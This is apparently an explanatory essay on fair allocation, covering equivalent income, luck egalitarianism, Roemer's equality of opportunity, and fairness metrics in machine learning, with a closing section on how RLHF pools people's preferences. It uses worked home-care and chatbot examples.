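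Even a good reference leaves a problem with very bad lives. *Measuring Well-Being and Lives Worth Living* (2019) points out that people disagree about what makes life worth living, so someone whose life is not worth living can have a higher equivalent income than someone whose life is. Suppose that in full health Ann would find life worth living on anything above 500 euros a month, while Bob would need 1,400. Ann's equivalent income is 1,100 and Bob's is 1,300, but by his own standard Bob's life is not worth living. The paper proposes subtracting each person's threshold from their equivalent income, which gives Ann 600 and Bob −100. This fits their own judgements better, but it gives priority to anyone who says that life would be worthless without a large income.

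### Equality in more than one thing

People who care about equality often want to reduce gaps in health, education and income directly. A natural principle is that an outcome improves when a person who has at least as much of everything as someone else, and more of something, gives them part of the difference. Decancq and colleagues explain that this principle conflicts with the Pareto principle whenever two people have different preferences.

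The therapy hours and transport vouchers show why. Ana values an hour at 3 and a voucher at 1, and Ben values each at 1. The agency's four plans use different total amounts.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Value to Ana, to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours, 0 vouchers | 6 hours, 8 vouchers | 18, 14 |
| 2 | 6 hours, 4 vouchers | 6 hours, 4 vouchers | 22, 10 |
| 3 | 4 hours, 11 vouchers | 0 hours, 11 vouchers | 23, 11 |
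| 4 | 2 hours, 11 vouchers | 2 hours, 11 vouchers | 17, 13 |

Going from plan 1 to plan 2 moves four vouchers from Ben, who has more, to Ana. Both clients prefer plan 3 to plan 2. Going from plan 3 to plan 4 moves two hours from Ana, who now has more, to Ben. But both clients prefer plan 1 to plan 4, so four improvements in a row bring the agency back to plan 1.

One solution is to ignore preferences and judge everyone by the same index, as most measures of inequality in several dimensions do. Supporters of equivalent income instead limit the principle to transfers between people with the same preferences. A rule that satisfies even this limited principle must give absolute priority to the worse off of two people with the same preferences, as maximin and leximin do, if it meets two other conditions. It must follow unanimous preferences, and it must compare two outcomes using only which lives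 each person would find as good as the ones those outcomes give them.

In 1988 the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson found that an allocator comparing equivalent incomes can create inequality between equally well-off people if it gives the worse off less than absolute priority. Suppose two people have the same preferences, the same illness and 1,000 euros a month each. Either would pay 400 for full health on that income, 340 on an income of 900 and 440 on an income of 1,100. Taking 100 euros from one and giving it to the other changes their equivalent incomes from 600 each to 560 and 660. The total rises by 20, so an allocator that maximized the total would make the transfer. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't necessarily prevent this, since the transfer still counts as an improvement under the η formula at η = 4.

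Fleurbaey suggests that we might accept some transfers from a poorer person to a richer one. In his example, both people are in less than full health, and the transfer changes their equivalent incomes from 80 and 150 to 75 and 190. He argues that anyone who thinks the second pair of incomes is better for two healthy people should think the same here, because each person finds their actual life as good as a healthy life at their equivalent income. The argument is valid, but the example is strange because the richer person's income rises from 200 to 210 while the amount they would pay for good health falls from 50 to 20.

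His other reply is to accept absolute priority for the worst off, which he says many fair-division theorists welcome. This stops the transfer between the two people on 1,000 euros, but it will appeal mainly to people who already favor maximin.

### Finding out what people would pay

Researchers estimate equivalent incomes in three ways. The first is to study people's choices. In 1983, the economist Mervyn King used housing choices to estimate how a change in housing subsidies would affect people's equivalent incomes. This method works only where people have real options and choose sensibly. Nobody gets to choose between being ill on 2,000 euros and being healthy on 1,100, so researchers can learn little from choices about how much people value health.

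The second way is to ask people directly. Fleurbaey, Luchini and colleagues, in *Equivalent income and fair evaluation of health care*, ran a pilot survey in the Marseille area. According to Da Costa and colleagues, it asked 542 people how much less they would have been willing to spend each month over the past year to be in perfect health, with answers from 0 to more than 1,500 euros. A fifth refused to answer or didn't know. Of 435 respondents, a fifth said they would not have accepted a lower income even to avoid the year's health problems. Taken literally, that answer makes a person's equivalent income equal to their actual income, as if they had been healthy all year. But some may only have been objecting to the idea of paying for health.

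A larger French survey of 2,413 people included a similar question and focused on those with high blood pressure. Researchers used the survey to study priorities in health insurance. In another pilot, some of the 52 participants were puzzled by the idea of spending less once they were healthy, because they expected better health to let them spend more.

The third way uses life satisfaction data. Researchers estimate how much satisfaction rises with income and with each other part of life, and work out how much income would make up for a shortfall in the others. The usual formula is:

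ln y* = ln y − Σⱼ (γⱼ/β)(x̃ⱼ − xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the person's level of health or some other part of life, and x̃ⱼ is its reference level. A one-unit rise in xⱼ adds γⱼ points of satisfaction, and a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income adds β points. If γⱼ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, someone who earns 2,000 euros and is 2 points short of full health has an equivalent income of 2,000 × e^(−0.8), or about 899 euros.

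The formula uses satisfaction scores without treating them as welfare. If Ben scores every kind of life higher than Ana does, the difference cancels out because it raises the scores of his actual life and the reference life equally. But researchers have to assume that people give higher scores to the lives they prefer, an assumption Da Costa and colleagues call untestable. The result is also very sensitive to β. If β is 1 instead of 0.5, the same person's equivalent income is about 1,341 euros. Errors in reported income tend to make the estimate of β too low, and the estimate is also affected if satisfied people earn more because they are satisfied.

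### One survey, three methods

In February 2022, a Dutch survey used a more careful method. It asked each person to choose between their own life and one with perfect health and social relationships but half their income, then raised or lowered the income in the second life according to the answer. Someone like Ann, who cares only about income and health, would reject full health on 1,000 euros, then accept it on 1,500, then accept it on 1,250. After ten answers, the method would place her equivalent income within about 2 euros. In a preliminary draft, *Measuring multidimensional well-being when preferences differ*, Burone and Decancq (2023) report that people would give up 24% of their income on average for perfect health and relationships.

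They also compared this method with the other two survey methods. Average equivalent income was 1,378 euros with the series of choices, but 1,565 euros in a randomly selected group that first answered a direct question about the amount. The difference was no longer statistically significant among people who gave exact answers. The satisfaction formula produced absurdly low figures. For an employed woman above the median age with average health and relationships, it put equivalent income at 0.033% of her income, or about 60 cents a month on an income of 1,800 euros.

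The series of choices and the satisfaction formula also ranked people differently. This matters because a ranking could be useful even if the amounts were wrong, as long as the order was right. When Burone and Decancq divided people into ten equal groups from worst off to best off, the two methods put only 18% of people in the same group, and 45% in the same group or a neighboring one. Chance alone would produce about 10% and 28%. Da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues later surveyed almost 2,000 French people and also found large differences among four methods (*Eliciting preferences for well-being measurement*).

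The first question may also influence later answers. Burone and Leitner (2025) studied this in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay* by varying the first price they offered people for better health. Their results suggest that the Dutch figures may be too close to half of each person's income, because every series of questions began at that amount.

### People who don't know

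In the Dutch survey, people could also answer "Don't know", which ended the questions. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, found that 26% of 2,050 adults gave this answer at least once. These respondents took longer over it than over other answers, so most were probably not just trying to finish quickly.

An allocator then has a range for each of these people instead of a figure. If Ben earns 1,600 euros and answers "Don't know" to the first question, his equivalent income could be anything from 0 to 1,600. One response is to rank him above or below someone else only if their ranges don't overlap, which was enough to rank 88% of pairs in the Dutch data. An agency that needs a complete ranking has to choose a point in the range, and that choice largely determines who comes last:

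| The worst-off tenth, using | Answered "Don't know" | Average monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 65% | 1,606 euros |
| Middle of the range | 32% | 1,111 euros |
| Top of the range | 20% | 1,075 euros |

Fewer than half of the people in the worst-off tenth under the first method are still there under the last. Using the bottom of the range moves uncertain people on ordinary incomes ahead of people who are clearly badly off, even though it looks cautious. Burone and Decancq argue that no choice is neutral.

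The middle of the range seems the best default, partly because of the reasons people gave for answering "Don't know". In the 2023 draft, 23% of these people said the two lives were equally good, so the income on offer, which was the middle of the range, was their equivalent income. Another 14% said the difference was too small. But 45% said their income was already too low to imagine having less, and the middle of the range may be badly wrong for them.

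### Using it to allocate care

The data would be quick to collect. The Dutch respondents spent about three minutes on the choices, including the instructions, after confirming their income and their scores for health and relationships. But people in worse health were more likely to answer "Don't know", and a home-care agency's clients are often in poor health. Some have dementia and couldn't answer the questions at all.

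A more serious problem is that clients would gain by exaggerating. If an agency first helped the person with the lowest equivalent income, Ann (1,100 euros) would come before Bob (1,300 euros). Bob could go first by claiming that he would pay 500 euros for full health instead of 200, which would lower his figure to 1,000. Nobody will ever charge him the 500 euros, so the agency cannot test the claim. The Dutch respondents had nothing to gain from lying, so their answers are no guide to what clients would say.

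As with satisfaction scores, the agency could avoid this by using an average from a general survey. If people with this illness would pay 550 euros on average to be healthy, Ann's equivalent income is 1,450 euros and Bob's is 950. Bob then goes first although the illness bothers him less, and the agency no longer respects individual preferences, which was the main reason to use equivalent income.

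This and the disagreement between methods make equivalent income unsuitable for now for automatically ranking individual clients. It is more promising for comparing policies that affect large groups, where individual errors matter less and nobody's answer changes their own care. Fleurbaey, Luchini and colleagues propose using it to set the weights in cost-benefit analyses of health care. If a government applied the Green Book's exponent of 1.3 to ordinary income, a gain to people like Ann would count about 0.69 times as much as an equal gain to people like Bob. If it applied the exponent to equivalent income, and also measured the gains in equivalent income, Ann's would count about 1.24 times as much as Bob's.

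## Holding people responsible for their choices

None of the rules so far depends on how a person came to need help. Suppose Ben became disabled in a motorcycle crash and wasn't wearing a helmet. Many people would think he has a weaker claim to extra care than if he had been born disabled. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck, but not through their own choices. Economists who work on this idea use "circumstances" to mean the causes people aren't responsible for, and "effort" to mean the causes they are. Effort in this sense includes choices like Ben's decision about the helmet, as well as hard work.

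If Ben's low conversion rate is bad luck, a luck egalitarian allocator gives Ana 20 hours and Ben 80, which makes them equally well off. If it results entirely from his choice, the allocator treats him as if he still had Ana's conversion rate and gives each of them 50 hours.

### Luck, choice and expensive tastes

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck from brute luck. Option luck is how a gamble turns out when the person could have foreseen the risk and declined it, and all other luck is brute luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives winning a lottery as an example of option luck and suddenly going blind from a genetic condition as an example of brute luck. If someone could have insured against blindness at a reasonable price and chose not to, their blindness is still brute luck, but being worse off because of it is partly option luck.

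Many cases are harder to classify. A farmer might have to choose between a 75% risk of losing his crop to cold and a 70% risk of losing it to flooding. If he takes the first risk and the cold ruins him, he chose that risk, but the alternative was almost as likely to ruin him. Someone who is burned while rescuing a stranger from a fire also took a deliberate risk, yet it seems unfair not to compensate her. A home-care agency would face this problem with clients who hurt their backs lifting a disabled husband or mother.

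Dworkin also holds people responsible for their preferences. Suppose Ana is happy with library books and Ben enjoys nothing but opera. An agency that equalized welfare would have to buy Ben tickets. Dworkin thinks Ben should pay for his expensive taste himself, and equivalent income similarly doesn't count people as worse off for being hard to please. The philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen and the economist John Roemer hold people responsible only for what they chose. If Ben grew up among singers and never decided to love opera, they would count his taste as bad luck. Roemer and Trannoy, in *Inequality of Opportunity*, call Dworkin's position the preference view and the alternative the control view.

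The control view needs some refinement. In one of Arneson's examples, a woman deliberately develops a taste for long drives, reasonably expecting gasoline to stay cheap, and then the price soars. She chose the taste, but she had no control over the price. Cohen considered a religious believer who never chose his faith and suffers guilt because of it. He concluded that nobody owes the believer compensation, because the believer wouldn't give up the guilt if he could. This seems right about the believer, but Ben may not want to stop loving opera either, even though he would gladly pay less for it.

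### Compensation against reward

Wherever they draw the line between circumstances and effort, luck egalitarians hold two principles. Compensation requires that people who make equal effort end up with equal outcomes. Reward requires that people in equal circumstances receive equal transfers, so that anyone who does better through effort keeps the difference. Compensation alone isn't enough, because giving everyone the same outcome regardless of effort would satisfy it.

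The two principles can conflict. Suppose four workers each have an income equal to their circumstances times their effort, and each factor is either 1 or 3. Their incomes are 1, 3, 3 and 9, and the government can only move money among them.

- The two who make little effort earn 1 and 3. Compensation requires the disadvantaged one to receive 2 more in transfers than the advantaged one.
- The two who make a lot of effort earn 3 and 9, so here compensation requires a gap of 6.
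- Reward requires the same transfer for both disadvantaged workers, and the same transfer for both advantaged workers. The gap must therefore be the same at both levels of effort, but it can't be both 2 and 6.

If income were circumstances plus effort, the workers would earn 2, 4, 4 and 6, and a gap of 2 would satisfy both principles. The conflict arises because worse circumstances also reduce what people gain from effort.

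*Redistribution and compensation* (Fleurbaey and Bossert, 1996) analyzed two compromises, and *Equality and responsibility* (Bosmans and Öztürk, 2021) set out formulas for them. The first keeps compensation by paying each worker what their effort would earn on average across everybody's circumstances, which is 2 for little effort and 6 for a lot. The second keeps reward. Circumstances change earnings by 4 on average across everybody's effort, so it takes 2 from each advantaged worker and gives 2 to each disadvantaged one.

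| Worker | Income before | Keeping compensation | Keeping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, little effort | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Disadvantaged, a lot of effort | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Advantaged, little effort | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Advantaged, a lot of effort | 9 | 6 | 7 |

The second compromise overcompensates the disadvantaged worker who makes little effort and undercompensates the one who makes a lot. But each background group averages 4 under both compromises, so an auditor who compared only the group averages would find nothing wrong with either. Fleurbaey and Peragine, in *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity*, trace the dispute to a wider conflict between judging people's prospects before anyone knows their effort and comparing people who turn out to have made the same effort.

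The first compromise also satisfies a proportional version of reward, since it doubles both disadvantaged incomes and cuts both advantaged ones by a third. This works only because income here is a simple product. If each worker also had one unit of income from another source, they would start with 2, 4, 4 and 10, and compensation would conflict with proportional reward too.

Neither compromise determines how much more welfare people should get for making more effort. In an example from *Compensation and Responsibility* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet 2006), a person's welfare is their effort times the sum of their background and the resources they receive. One policy gives welfare of 6 to people who make little effort and 18 to those who make a lot, while another gives 3 and 27. Both fully compensate for background, but the second produces more total welfare because people who try hard get more out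 of each unit of resources. The second also takes resources from those who try less, which goes well beyond letting them bear the consequences of their choices. Fleurbaey and Maniquet found no philosopher who explicitly defended this policy.

### Roemer's procedure

Effort is hard to observe, and circumstances affect it. A student who shares a bedroom with three siblings may study less than one with her own desk, however determined she is. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, explains how a planner can compare people's effort anyway:

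1. Choose the outcome that matters, such as income or life expectancy, and list the available policies.
2. List the circumstances, and sort people into types whose members have nearly the same ones.
3. Rank people by outcome within their own type. A person's percentile in that ranking is the measure of their effort.
4. Compare people at the same percentile in different types. In the version Roemer developed in the 1990s, the planner finds the worst-off type at each percentile and picks the policy that gives these people the highest average outcome.

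Suppose a rehabilitation service treats some clients who have a helper at home and others who live alone. It can either send physiotherapists only to those who live alone or spread the visits across all clients. The table gives invented figures for three clients of each type and lists the client with a helper first in each pair.

| Rank within type | Exercise sessions a week | Mobility score, visits to those living alone | Mobility score, visits to everybody |
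|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 12, 6 | 80, 60 | 90, 45 |
| Middle | 8, 4 | 60, 45 | 70, 35 |
| Bottom | 4, 2 | 40, 30 | 50, 25 |

A client who lives alone and completes four sessions counts as trying as hard as a client who has a helper and completes eight. Roemer reasons that living alone makes exercise harder, so he attributes the low numbers to the type rather than to the individuals in it. Both policies produce a total score of 315, so a planner who maximized the total would be indifferent. Clients living alone are worse off at every rank. Their average is 45 under the first policy and 35 under the second, so Roemer's planner chooses the first.

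The procedure works better for choosing policies than for choosing people. If there is only one place on a course, the top client of each type has an equal claim to it. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) calls this an "apples and oranges problem" and points out that the theory gives no way to choose between the top clients of different types.

### Effort in machine learning

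*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) turns Roemer's rule into a constraint on predictive models. It treats the model as the policy and divides the data about each person into features the person is accountable for and features they are not. A person's advantage is what they get from the model's decision minus what they should get based on the accountable features alone. If someone's experience merits a salary of $50,000 and the model sets it at $46,000, their advantage is −$4,000. The constraint requires advantage to have the same distribution in every group at each effort rank.

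In one example, the applicants are two women and two men. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, the other woman has three, and the other man has seven. A rule based on John Rawls's idea of equal opportunity gives Alice and Bob the same prospects because they have the same education. Under Roemer's rule, Alice ranks first among the women and Bob second among the men, so her prospects should match those of the man with seven years.

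Heidari and colleagues also show that some familiar fairness measures rest on hidden assumptions about responsibility. Equality of odds, for example, requires that among people who would repay a loan, a model approves the same share of each group, and likewise among people who wouldn't. This amounts to equal opportunity only if everyone who would repay is equally accountable for repaying, and everyone who wouldn't is equally accountable for defaulting. The measure could also apply to a tool that offers rehabilitation places to clients who are predicted to finish the course. If people who live alone drop out because nobody can drive them to sessions, the tool could satisfy equality of odds while in effect holding them responsible for having no driver.

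*Effort-aware Fairness* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures effort more directly. It adapts Newton's formula for force, multiplying a person's recent improvement by a score for the disadvantages holding that person back, such as childhood poverty. If two people's incomes each rose by $10,000 last year and one has twice the disadvantage score, the formula counts that person as having made twice the effort. In the paper's experiment, people judging fairness gave more weight to how a record had changed over time than to its total. That supports looking at change, but incomes also rise when a local employer expands, and the formula would count that as effort.

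*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) looks instead at future effort. It calculates the least that rejected applicants would have to do to get a loan and compares the averages between groups. The paper treats a gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness, since one group's applicants may be less likely to repay. This limit is sensible because, as Arif Khan and colleagues note, a bank needs customers who will repay, and someone who would have repaid with better luck doesn't meet that need.

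*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) argues that equal-opportunity measures suit only decisions that should depend on what people deserve. Home care exists mainly to meet needs, so an agency that adopted such a measure would change the service's purpose.

### Abandoning the reckless

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that luck egalitarians would abandon people whose reckless choices ruined them. On a strict version of the view, paramedics could leave Ben at the roadside without doing him any injustice. Fleurbaey, who discussed a similar motorcyclist, thinks justice requires helping anyone who would otherwise be very badly off, whatever they did. Dworkin's supporters reply that rescuing Ben may be a duty of charity, but that he has no right to make careful people pay for his gamble. The philosopher Peter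 Vallentyne would allow a society to announce in advance that it will tax lucky gamblers to help unlucky ones. A public health service that treats all injuries does something similar, since the people who pay for it know in advance whom it will treat.

Anderson herself thinks everyone should be able to take part in society and politics as an equal. This protects Ben, but luck egalitarians have two replies. If Ana and Ben can both already take part as equals, Anderson's view gives no reason to help whichever of them is worse off. And if the standard of participation is high, other people must keep paying to bring someone back up to it after each foolish decision. The second reply has some force against an expensive guarantee, but much less when the help is with washing and dressing.

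Anderson also objected that the theory requires "demeaning and intrusive judgments" about people's capacity for responsibility. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff made a related point about "shameful revelations". To get help, an unemployed man might have to convince an official that he has no talent anyone would pay for.

Roemer answers that a government can often avoid asking people for private details. In his example, rich and poor people both get cancer, but only poor people get tuberculosis. A health ministry can narrow the gap in life expectancy by spending more on tuberculosis and giving every patient with the disease the same treatment. If it needs private details to set the budget, it can collect them from a small random sample. Roemer grants that questioning every patient might narrow the gap further, but says it would reduce patients' privacy and their trust in their doctors to some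 extent. This is a good answer for dividing a budget between services, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between two patients for one liver.

### Whether luck can justify equality

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theory's aim of removing luck can't justify equality. Two people might be stranded on separate islands, one fertile and one barren, until a stranger dumps a shipload of fertilizer on the barren one and makes them equally well off. Neither of them controlled this, so their equality is as much a matter of luck as their inequality was.

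Arneson answered that equality is the starting point and that responsibility only explains when departures from it are acceptable. Cohen accepted that removing luck is no argument for egalitarianism, because it is part of what his kind of egalitarianism means. These replies save the theory from contradiction, but they give no reason for equality to someone who doesn't already favor it.

*How to be a Responsibility-Sensitive Egalitarian* appeals to the value of our social practices of holding one another responsible, instead of aiming to remove luck. On this view, an agency might reasonably give away the slot of a client who keeps missing visits without notice, because people fairly expect each other to keep appointments. It wouldn't need to investigate how the client became disabled. This version is much easier to apply, partly because the agency can see the relevant conduct.

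### Alcohol and transplants

Rahim writes in *Applying Luck Egalitarianism to Health Resource Allocation* that most American health care does not explicitly consider why a person became ill when making decisions. As an exception, Rahim cites patients with alcohol use disorder, who may be ineligible for a liver transplant. This can't be a general rule, since alcohol-related disease is among the most common reasons for the operation.

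A hospital could count drinking against a patient because it lowers the expected benefit of treatment or because the patient chose to drink. Suppose one patient drank heavily until five years ago, another never drank, and doctors expect each to gain eight years from a liver transplant. A hospital that ranks patients by predicted benefit, as Britain's liver score does, has no reason to prefer either. A luck egalitarian hospital, which holds people responsible for their choices, would prefer the one who never drank. If the former drinker would gain only six years, both hospitals would choose the other patient, and an outsider couldn't tell from that choice which hospital was assigning blame.

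Researchers have also used public opinion about drinking to design an allocator. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. A computer looks for the plan that matches the most patients, and several plans often tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman and colleagues used the public's judgements to break these ties. They asked people to choose between invented patients who differed in age, other health problems and how much they drank before their diagnosis, then turned the answers into a weight for each kind of patient. The program chose the tied plan with the highest total weight.

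Because the weights were used only to break ties, they never reduced the number of patients matched. But respondents could have given heavy drinkers lower priority because they blamed them or because they expected them to benefit less from a transplant, and a single weight combines the two reasons. If the agency already had a good medical estimate of benefit, the weight could count the same drinking twice. People's answers also vary. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave people the same kidney dilemmas in ten sessions over two weeks and found that they changed their answers to controversial ones roughly 10% to 18% of the time.

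A penalty for drinking also gives patients a reason to lie to doctors, who need the truth to treat them. Rahim objects that such penalties treat social disadvantage as a choice, and that it is discrimination to treat two disabled people differently because one seems responsible for the disability. This objection applies to the case of Ben's helmet. Rahim would limit responsibility to cases with a clear choice and little risk of making existing disadvantages worse, such as tourists who injure themselves doing something dangerous. Even then, asking tourists to buy insurance before they travel seems better than moving them down a waiting list afterward.

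### Whether data can separate choice from circumstance

Every choice has causes, and if people aren't responsible for the causes, perhaps they aren't responsible for the choice. If so, all inequality is bad luck, and most writers think luck egalitarianism then becomes a demand for equal outcomes. Roemer rejects that conclusion and holds people responsible for calm, considered decisions even if science could one day explain them. When a colleague proposed counting brain scans as circumstances in a study of several countries, Roemer objected that every action has some matching brain state, so finding one doesn't excuse anybody. But he treats everything children do or experience before an age of consent, perhaps 16, as a circumstance, which leaves adults responsible for much less than most welfare systems assume.

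Effort can also depend on talent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Adam, who has little talent and makes little effort, and Beatrice, who has a lot of both. Suppose each would have behaved like the other if their talents had been reversed. Adam can fairly complain that Beatrice's greater reward is due to luck. If the planner instead rewards the effort people would make on average across different levels of talent, Beatrice can complain that a third person, Claude, works exactly as hard as she does but gets more because he would have worked hard whatever his level of talent. The people in this example agree on all the facts, so a survey could not settle their dispute.

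Missing data makes people look more responsible than they are. If the rehabilitation service doesn't record depression, for example, depressed clients who live alone will tend to rank near the bottom of their type, and the procedure will attribute their low rank to lack of effort. Recording more circumstances reduces this error but leaves fewer people in each type. Five circumstances, three with two levels and two with four, produce 128 types, or about 8,000 people per type in a population of a million. According to Roemer, Sweden's records allow more than a thousand types, while no developing country has enough data for a fine division. He concludes that the usual estimates of how much inequality comes from circumstances are lower bounds.

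Roemer replies to critics that social science aims to be approximately right, and that every model leaves something out. This reply is reasonable when a ministry is dividing a budget, since a lower bound can be enough to show that one group needs more help, but it doesn't justify reducing a particular person's care.

Ben's case shows how large the error could be. He might have been hurt even with a helmet, so his choice may explain only part of his disability. An allocator that held him responsible for only that part would need to know what his conversion rate would have been with a helmet, and would then equalize welfare as if he had that rate. He should get about 74 hours if his welfare from h hours would have been 6√h, but about 55 if it would have been 9√h. The 19-hour difference depends on how badly he would have been hurt if he had worn a helmet, which the agency cannot observe.

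## How current AI models weigh people against each other

Unlike a home-care agency that chooses to reduce Ben's hours because of the helmet, a chatbot's developer seldom decides how to weigh one user against another. RLHF involves such a weighting anyway, because it trains a model on the pooled choices of people who want different things. Researchers have also begun to test how finished models divide things among people when asked to.

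### How RLHF pools choices

In the usual form of RLHF, people choose between two answers at a time, and the developer scores the answers so that the scores predict these choices as well as possible. The AI model then learns to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, treats each choice as a noisy signal of utility. If answer X gives someone d more units of utility than answer Y, they choose X with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 50% when d is 0, 73% when d is 1 and 92% when d is 2.5.

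*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that this formula can describe a single unreliable judge. Developers apply it to everyone's choices at once, as if they all came from one person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical user". Disagreement between users then looks like random error by one judge. If half the users strongly prefer X and the other half strongly prefer Y, each answer wins half the comparisons, just as it would if every user were indifferent.

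Suppose X is a short answer about a medicine and Y is a longer one with warnings. Ana and Cara prefer the short answer, but Ben takes other drugs and needs the warnings.

| User | Difference in utility | Chooses X |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 in favor of X | 73% |
| Cara | 1 in favor of X | 73% |
| Ben | 2.5 in favor of Y | 8% |
| All three | 0.5 in favor of Y | 51% |

Y gives higher total utility, but X wins 51% of the pooled choices and gets the higher score. Y would win if Ben preferred it by more than about 3.2 units. But his influence is limited because his chance of choosing X is already 8% and can't fall below 0. If Ana and Cara each preferred X by 1.1 units instead of 1, X would win however much Ben needed the warnings.

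The claim that Y produces more total utility depends on how the formula measures utility. One unit is whatever difference makes a person choose the better answer 73% of the time, so Ben's 2.5 units mean only that he picks Y 92% of the time. He may care more than Ana and Cara do, or he may care just as much but read the answers more carefully. His choices would be the same in either case, so the formula counts careful reading as stronger preference. This is a unit comparison much like normalization, except that it scales everyone's utility to have the same amount of noise instead of the same range or variance.

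*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that people must rank three or more answers to reveal the different kinds of people in the pool, because choices between two answers can't. Rankings would help a developer notice that someone belongs to a group with different needs, but they would not show whether that person answers consistently because they care about the outcome or because they pay attention.

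### How much utility pooling can lose

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that when the differences between answers follow a bell curve, the pooled scores reflect a weighted average of people's utilities. People who answer more consistently are treated as having stronger preferences, but their utilities get less weight. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is their chance of choosing a given answer. This is 0.20 for someone who is 73% likely to choose one answer and 0.07 for someone who is 92% likely to.

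Gölz and colleagues measure how bad the result can be by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method produces. In the example, if each person gets nothing from the answer they like less, Y produces 2.5 units and X produces 2, a ratio of 1.25.

To compare methods, Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and use a number, β, for how consistently people choose. At β = 5, someone who gets the maximum utility from one answer and none from the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. At β = 5, this means no method can guarantee users more than about 40% of the average utility they could have had.

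RLHF does worse. Its worst-case distortion is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when the developer keeps the new model close to the original, as is usual in practice. For some ways of choosing which answers to compare, β places no limit on the distortion. An alternative called Nash learning selects a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. It achieves the β/2 limit in every setting that Gölz and colleagues study. This limit is a good reason to prefer Nash learning when the worst case matters, but it wouldn't help Ben, because X wins 51% of the comparisons and Nash learning would also choose X.

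Distortion grows as people answer more consistently, because consistent answers reveal less about how much they care. If we divide all three preferences in the example by ten, Ana and Cara each choose X about 52% of the time and Ben chooses it about 44% of the time. X then wins only 49.6% of the comparisons, so Y gets the higher score. If everyone always chose the answer they preferred, their choices would show only which answer that was, and X would win two to one.

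Pooled scores can also depend on which other answers people see. Suppose 60 users rank X first, then Y, then Z, while 40 rank Y first, then Z, then X, and all of them choose consistently. If the developer compares only X and Y, X wins with 60%. If the developer adds Z and compares every pair equally often, X still wins 60% of its comparisons, but Y wins 70% because everybody prefers it to Z. Y now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind and nobody ranks Z first.

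Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which chooses the scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible instead of trying to match the percentages. When a developer can give every answer any score, this amounts to the Kemeny-Young rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements. In the example with Z, the sign estimator puts X first. In a test on simulated people modeled on real users, it reduced disagreement with the group's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

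The sign estimator is easy to adopt, because it only changes how the developer measures errors in training. But to prove that it ranks answers by average utility, Aouad and colleagues assume that preferences are symmetric around their average, so that strong preferences on one side balance those on the other. Their test on simulated people didn't assume symmetry, so the method can improve on pooling without it, but it then isn't guaranteed to give the right answer. Ana, Ben and Cara's preferences aren't symmetric, because Ben is far to one side of the average and nobody is equally far to the other. The average slightly favors Y, but the sign estimator would also choose X, because X wins 51% of the choices. The method may therefore fail to protect a small group with an unusually serious need.

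### Stopping people from exaggerating

Users could also sway the pooled choices by exaggerating their preferences. If Ana always chooses X instead of choosing it 73% of the time, X's share of the pooled choices rises from 51% to 60%. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that exaggerating in this way benefits the user under ordinary RLHF, assuming that each participant's preferences are a weighted sum of measurable features.

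One method summarizes a model's decisions as a list of numbers called its impact. For a system that chooses between kidney patients, the list might show how many more years of life the chosen patients gain, and how much longer they have waited, than patients chosen at random would. Suppose the chosen patients gain two more years of life on average but have waited one year less. A participant who puts a weight of 3 on a year of life and 2 on a year of waiting gets 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4 units from these choices. A designer can then easily add up the units across participants and maximize the total while guaranteeing everyone some minimum.

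Under the same assumptions, RLHF has the same average effect on everyone as answering each question by picking a random participant and copying their choice. A group that makes 2% of the choices therefore decides about 2% of the questions. Developers give some people more weight than others when they decide whom to recruit, even if they never set explicit weights.

A designer can stop participants from exaggerating by recording only which option each one prefers, not how strongly. Participants then do best by answering honestly, but the designer no longer learns that Ben's need is greater. If the system follows the preference of a randomly chosen participant, it chooses X two-thirds of the time, which produces less total utility than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rule can lose a share of the achievable utility arbitrarily close to 100% when a few people have very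 strong preferences and everyone else has weak ones on the other side. Other rules also make honesty the best strategy, though nobody has a complete description of them.

The losses were smaller in real data. Wojtowicz and colleagues used people's choices in four areas to compare following a random participant with maximizing total utility. The majority's lead is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a question.

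| Choices between | Utility lost | Majority's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Victims in imagined car accidents | 41.8% | 41 points |

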